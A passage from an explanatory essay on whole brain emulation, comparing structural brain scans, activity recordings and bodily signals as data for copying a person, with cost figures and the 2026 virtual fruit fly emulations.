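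A structural scan could show the second connection even though it had never carried a signal. Once engineers had built an emulation from the scan, they could show it a spider and see how it reacted. A scan could also capture a memory that recordings miss. If Anna never thinks about the hidden ring while the sensors are running, they can't pick up her memory of it, but the memory presumably persists in the connections between her neurons.

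Real brains are less tidy than this example. The cell for leggy shapes might respond a little to a crab on the beach, and a recording would then contain some evidence about *w*₂. Researchers can also alter neurons so that light switches them on or off, a technique called optogenetics. Zanichelli and colleagues report proposals to use it to map how every neuron in the roundworm *C. elegans* affects the others. They stress that recordings alone often can't determine the strengths of connections, because several sets of strengths would produce the same activity. Switching on Anna's leggy-shape cell would reveal *w*₂ without a spider, but nobody could do this to billions of cells in a living person.

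A gentler method is to use a model to design the tests. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, researchers recorded how neurons in mice responded to 5,100 photographs and trained a network to predict the responses. They then used the network to create new images and tested these on the same neurons. A similar process could search for pictures that would distinguish two candidate copies of Anna, although someone would still have to show her the pictures.

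### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A structural brain scan is the closest thing a person has to a network's weights. The forum post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* makes the same comparison. Copied weights were the only head start that worked in the distillation experiments, but today's scans don't provide the equivalent for a brain.

An electron microscope might show that the leggy-shape cell connects to the fear cell, but it would reveal little about which chemical the connection uses, and so whether *w*₂ is positive or negative. If the emulation had the wrong sign, spiders would calm it. The microscope also misses most of the proteins in a cell's membrane. A participant in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion of one plan for scanning human brains, suspected that dozens of kinds of these proteins matter. He put the chance that measuring them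 would delay the plan at about 70%. His estimate was about 30% for glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, which may also influence how neurons signal.

The same participant thought that much of memory may be stored in the density of receptors at each connection. If so, a scan that showed only shapes could miss Anna's memory of the ring, though the size of a connection might be a good enough guide to its strength. Zanichelli and colleagues say that expansion microscopy may help. It swells the tissue until a light microscope can resolve the connections, and chemists can label particular molecules at the same time.

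Chemical modulation is harder to capture. Some brain chemicals, and hormones from the body, change how whole groups of neurons respond. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers can track only a few of these substances at once and that most models leave them out. A copy without them might have all of Anna's connections but react to her brother in the same way whether she was rested, hungry or frightened. A scan also records the brain at only one moment, so an emulation would need the rules by which Anna's connections change to predict whether she would learn a fear from watching one friend panic.

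The cost of tracing a neuron and its connections has fallen from about $16,500 for the original roundworm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary sheet for the same report, projects about $1 by 2030 and gives budgets of $1 billion for a mouse and $100 billion for a human. Most of the money goes on checking the computer's tracing. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate that mapping a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, would cost $200–300 million for the images and $7–21 billion for human proofreaders.

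Recording the brain's activity lags behind mapping its wiring, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect it to keep lagging. The largest recordings in mice cover about a million neurons, or 1.4% of the total. They also say that researchers very rarely have both a wiring diagram and activity recordings from the same animal. A copy of a particular person would need both, and the activity would have to be recorded first because the scan that maps the wiring destroys the brain.

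### Flies in a computer

The fruit fly is the most advanced case. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had connected an emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the emulation has more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections. According to Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026), the virtual fly walks, feeds and cleans itself, and nobody programmed these behaviours by hand.

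Digitaltoo also describes what the engineers had to add to the wiring diagram. Every neuron follows the same simple equation, adding up its inputs and firing when they reach a threshold. A machine-learning program predicted whether each connection excites or inhibits. Every 15 milliseconds, the software turns events such as dust on the antennae into signals for particular sensory neurons. A separate model estimates what the visual neurons would do. For output, the software reads a handful of neurons, including two that control turning, one that sets walking speed and one that extends the mouthparts.

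Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) calls the fly a work in progress and a first step. Every healthy fly walks and feeds, so to show that the emulation had copied one fly's dispositions, the engineers would need a record of how that fly behaved before anyone sliced its brain.

Among other things, the engineers had to fill in the link between brain and body. A newer map, published in *Nature* in June 2026, traces how a fly's central nervous system interacts with the rest of the body. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* reports that earlier maps omitted these interactions, and that local circuits throughout the body's nervous system share control of behaviour. If humans are similar, a scan of Anna's brain alone would leave out part of what controls her behaviour.

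Another map, of a male fly's entire central nervous system, set off a craze that summer, with programmers connecting it to video games such as *Doom*. The map has over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations and wrote that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not simulate the whole path from sensation to movement. The programmer of the virtual fly that played *Beat Saber*, a game in which players slice blocks in time to music, said that the fly was overtrained on one song, failed on others and hardly used what it saw. A system can therefore contain a real wiring diagram and still have only memorised a performance.

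### Which data answers which objection

The table ranks the kinds of data a copy's makers could collect about Anna, starting with the one that would answer the most objections. Outward video comes from a camera pointed at her, and first-person video comes from one she wears. The second column assumes nobody tests her with a spider. Records of other people would add a population prior in every row.

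| Data about Anna | A fear never triggered | A memory never mentioned | A hidden bodily state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain structure | Yes, in principle | Yes, in principle | No, because hunger changes by the hour |
| Brain activity | No | If she recalls it during the recording | Largely, if the sensors reach the right regions |
| Bodily signals | No | Signs of recognition, but not the content | Largely |
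| First-person video | No | If the camera filmed the event | Clues, such as a skipped lunch |
| Outward video | No | Rarely | Clues, such as her posture |

Someone who worries that behaviour leaves out private thoughts would naturally add recordings of brain activity to the training data. These recordings would also address the example of the human in a box. A wristband may track hunger and tiredness nearly as well at a tiny fraction of the cost. A fear that nothing has ever set off could be found only in the brain's structure, and that would require a far more detailed scan than anyone can yet make of a human brain.

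The most complete record would combine all five, with sensors during Anna's life and a scan after her death. The copy's makers could then use the recordings to estimate what the scan doesn't show and to check whether the copy behaves as she did. But the scan would require cutting up her brain, which the skeleton AI was meant to make unnecessary.
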